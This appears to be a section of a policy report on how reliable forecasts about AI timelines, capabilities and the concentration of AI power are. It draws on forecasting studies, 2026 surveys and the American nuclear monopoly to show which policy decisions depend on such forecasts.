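How far a government should trust a probability for one of the Centre's endings depends on whether the claim is about timing, ability or structure. A claim about timing might be that AI will match human experts by 2030, and one about ability might be that an AI could someday run a large company alone. Claims about structure concern how many powers will control advanced AI. The common-good principle depends heavily on claims about structure, for which forecasters have the least evidence.

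People can check a forecast about timing on the date it names, if they agree on a test. One demonstration can prove that AI is able to do something, though no number of failures can prove that it never will. Forecasts about whether one AI project will dominate or many will share power are harder to check. Few past cases are comparable, because hardly any technology has given its first owner a chance to dominate everyone else. People also lack an agreed test, since one company with a million customers can count as one power or as many. Forecasts can also change what happens. If officials believe that one company is about to win, they may break it up or support it, so a forecast that fails may still have been a good one when it was made.

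Researchers have little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts of any kind are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result. Old forecasts are a poor substitute, because many are too vague to score and scoring others would require information that nobody can now obtain.

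### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Some of the best evidence comes from world politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible changes to national borders.

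The *Brier score* is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
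| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, same average rate for all | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, same average rate for all | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The "average rate" rows assign every candidate the frequency that turned out to be correct, which nobody could have known beforehand. The nuclear specialists still beat this baseline at 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others. Specialists on borders had no advantage over generalists. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because bomb engineering follows well-understood principles, while border politics doesn't.

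Forecasting which country or company will next catch up in AI is like the nuclear question, because forecasters can look for chips, engineers and money, as the specialists looked for weapons programmes. Forecasting who will be in control after several have caught up seems closer to the question about borders.

The study was small, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They describe the period as placid, whereas AI in 2026 is turbulent and changing quickly.

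Their forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a takeover in the next five years should therefore see a 41% chance over 25 years, unless there is a reason for the danger to fall.

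Forecasters can also score well despite judging the risk of a disaster badly. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for the others. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out, the specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The same problem would arise with a permanent AI dictatorship, because anyone who dismisses the possibility will have the better record every year until it happens.

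### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by 50 years, and 34 of them fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest.

The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but this came from a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that the analysis had apparently used a column recording how people reached their dates as if it recorded who was an expert. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people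 working on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The groups seem to differ, but the data are too sparse to establish which is more accurate.

Anyone who always predicts that AI will arrive in 20 years will eventually be right. If a prediction made that way in 2006 turned out to be correct in 2026, it would therefore be little evidence for the method.

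Armstrong and Sotala argued that predicted dates for AI are likely to be poor because people learn to forecast from feedback, and someone who predicts AI in 20 years may get none until near the end of their career. They also distinguished progress that needs only money and hard work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Its age was some evidence that a proof wasn't close, but mathematicians seldom tried to predict when one would come.

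Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. If developers can now get new ideas by using more computing power, some discoveries may become easier to schedule. It isn't yet clear that this applies to AI research itself, because Epoch AI's agents fell far short when they tried to invent a training method.

### A tournament that underestimated AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, it had 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of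 discussion barely changed either group's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
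| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

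Assuming that nothing would change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, and so did extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend. For AI in 2026, extending the trend is therefore hard to beat over a few years, but there is no similar trend to extend for the number of powers after superintelligence.

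The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the first of these questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so a government can't settle the disagreement about that risk by adopting the views of the most accurate forecasters.

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Making one philosopher the judge guarantees a clear answer, but people who reject his standard may not accept it. A forecasting question about whether the world had become unipolar would also need a judge.

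### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The panel estimated when most of its members would agree that such a system existed.

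For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults about nearer milestones. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered in August.

| Group | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
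| Panel's experts | 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours | Median of 2030 |
| Panel's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| American adults | The same | 39% expect it |

The first two dates look earlier than they are because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who holds both median views therefore gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance by some years after that.

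The forecasts conflict less than they appear to. A Nobel-level discovery is one achievement in one field, whereas the panel's AGI has to do almost every office job at a limited price, so a person could consistently expect the discovery in 2029 and AGI in 2050. American workers and Anthropic's staff still disagree about their own jobs. Only 5% of the workers think that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with over half of the staff, although the two groups hold similar views of what AI can do now. Staff may know more about what is coming, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

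None of these milestones concerns structure. A Nobel-level discovery could come from the only company at the frontier or from one of twenty.

Some of the answers also went out of date quickly. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Over 80% of the increase the experts had forecast for the rest of the year had already happened.

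Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, was a larger surprise. At launch, people could solve all its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Forecasters in March had almost no trend to extend, because they couldn't tell from scores near zero when scores would rise.

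Success on this test doesn't establish that AI can do every office job. But the panel answered before that result and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its median dates may well be later than the same people would give now. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks a group of individual forecasters. Only one of them moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 did. If they were all reacting to the same few models, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with separate information.

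### Principle 19

In Principle 19, "Capability Caution", the Asilomar signatories advised people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there was no consensus. They gave no date and didn't claim that AI has no limits.

Bart Selman told Conn that AI had stalled after exciting periods before, so the progress of the previous two or three years might not continue, but that nobody should assume it would stop. His forecast has held up well, because AI progress did continue and he had allowed for that without promising it.

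Dan Weld agreed with the principle but disliked that it seemed to him to imply superhuman general AI might come very soon. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, he was much more worried about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill people, than about an AI deciding to do so by itself. His concern about misuse looks sound now that anyone can download a model with advanced hacking abilities. But the systems that raise the danger of misuse have also become far more general, which weakens his confident claim that general AI was a distraction. The same research can now address both problems, for example by testing whether a model reliably refuses harmful tasks.

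Roman Yampolskiy recommended assuming that AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers prepare for the strongest attacker. He said people will still be in good shape if the assumption proves wrong. This is good advice for testing a safety measure, but it works less well for choosing between one project and many. A cryptographer who overestimates the attacker may only waste some computing on a longer key. A government that created a monopoly to prevent reckless competition would make dictatorship more likely, while encouraging more competitors to prevent dictatorship would make reckless competition more likely.

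The principle also does not justify assuming that AI will be able to do everything. Genewein and colleagues are certain that even superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and they warn against taking for granted that it could reverse ageing or restore the climate.

### Endpoints and paths

Someone could accept this uncertainty about dates and still claim to know where AI will end up. A ball dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, wherever it started. Competition may similarly spread any useful technology, whoever invents it, and physical limits may stop a leader's growth and let others catch up.

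Genewein and colleagues describe the endpoint of machine ability, which they call *Universal AI*, as well understood in theory, but they consider the pace of progress very hard to predict. Universal AI is a mathematical ideal, and knowing what the best possible reasoner would do is not enough to predict who will own real AI systems.

Tetlock and colleagues compare two schools of thought about forecasting. Optimists expect many systems to correct small disturbances. Sceptics reply that a small difference can also grow, and that nobody can know in advance which will happen. If one AI company is 10% ahead of its rival, for example, the sceptics' view implies that nobody can know whether the lead will shrink or grow.

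- If copying halves the gap every year, the lead shrinks to 0.3% after five years.
- If the lead helps the company improve, so that the gap grows by half every year, it reaches 76%.

Whether leads tend to shrink or grow matters much more here than the size of today's lead. The close race of 2026 is evidence that leads have tended to shrink so far. But Bostrom argues that this will reverse once AI does most of the research, and evidence from before then can't rule that out.

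A better argument for predicting endpoints is that some outcomes are permanent. If a singleton has a 1% chance of forming each year and would never dissolve, the chance that one exists is 63% after a century and 95% after 300 years. Someone might therefore reasonably expect a singleton eventually without giving a date, as Bostrom did.

Other outcomes may be permanent too. Several powers might agree on a treaty so well enforced that no single winner could ever emerge. If such a treaty has a 3% chance each year and a singleton has a 1% chance, and either would rule out the other, the singleton comes first only about a quarter of the time. If the two chances are swapped, it comes first about three-quarters of the time. The endpoint then depends on which event happens first, so a forecaster must also predict the path.

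### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That lag of 49 months was about 16 times as long as the lag of the best open-weight AI model in December 2026.

Forecasts of how long another country would take to match the American atomic bomb varied widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take as long as 20. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Bush and Conant came closest, reasoning that no country could keep the bomb to itself permanently because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts.

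The United States did not turn its nuclear lead into lasting dominance. It had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have advanced into western Europe. In the terms of the Lag-Attack-Defense model, permanently disabling the Soviet Union might have taken longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

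American leaders also chose not to try. In 1946 they proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening war to obtain such control while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. A different president might have listened to them, so the outcome depended partly on who was president.

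Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project shortened the Soviet lag, and a thief could copy a model's weights far more easily than a bomb factory. But unlike an atomic bomb, AI may help design its own successors. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer with a 49-month lead would have about 12,000 times as much as its rival. The American atomic monopoly is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a long lead always brings dominance, but weak evidence about a lead that helps the leader get further ahead.

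People's responses to a forecast can keep it from coming true. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 only nine had them. Governments shared his fear and negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, so his warning may have helped keep the number down.

### Which decisions need a forecast of structure

Some choices require a forecast of whether AI development will be concentrated in one developer or spread across many. A government that merges its AI companies is betting that a race is more dangerous than a monopoly. An investor who buys shares in only one developer is betting on a single winner, and anyone who relies on a windfall clause with a very high threshold is partly making the same bet.

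Other measures help whether there is one frontier developer or ten. These include keeping criminals from stealing model weights, laying internet cables in poor countries, and charging a flat tax on AI profits.

When the two kinds of measure compete for money, it helps to calculate how likely an outcome would have to be to justify a policy that depends on it. Suppose one policy is worth 10 if a single power emerges and −5 if several do, while another is worth 4 in both cases. The first is better only if the chance of a single power is above 60%. If credible forecasters' estimates range from 20% to 80%, the second is the safer choice, especially if the first would be hard to undo.

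Instead of relying on a forecast, a government can sometimes pass a law that takes effect only if a specified event happens. For example, a law could let rivals license the leading company's older models once its lead passed nine months. The law has to take effect early, however, because a company with a decisive advantage might ignore it.

If a forecast of structure is unavoidable, it should specify what to count, the date and who will judge the result. "AI will be centralised" specifies none of these. A better question is whether, on 31 December 2030, any one developer's best public model will be more than 12 months ahead of every rival's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters would need separate questions about private models and about who controls the developer, but each answer would give them some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing.
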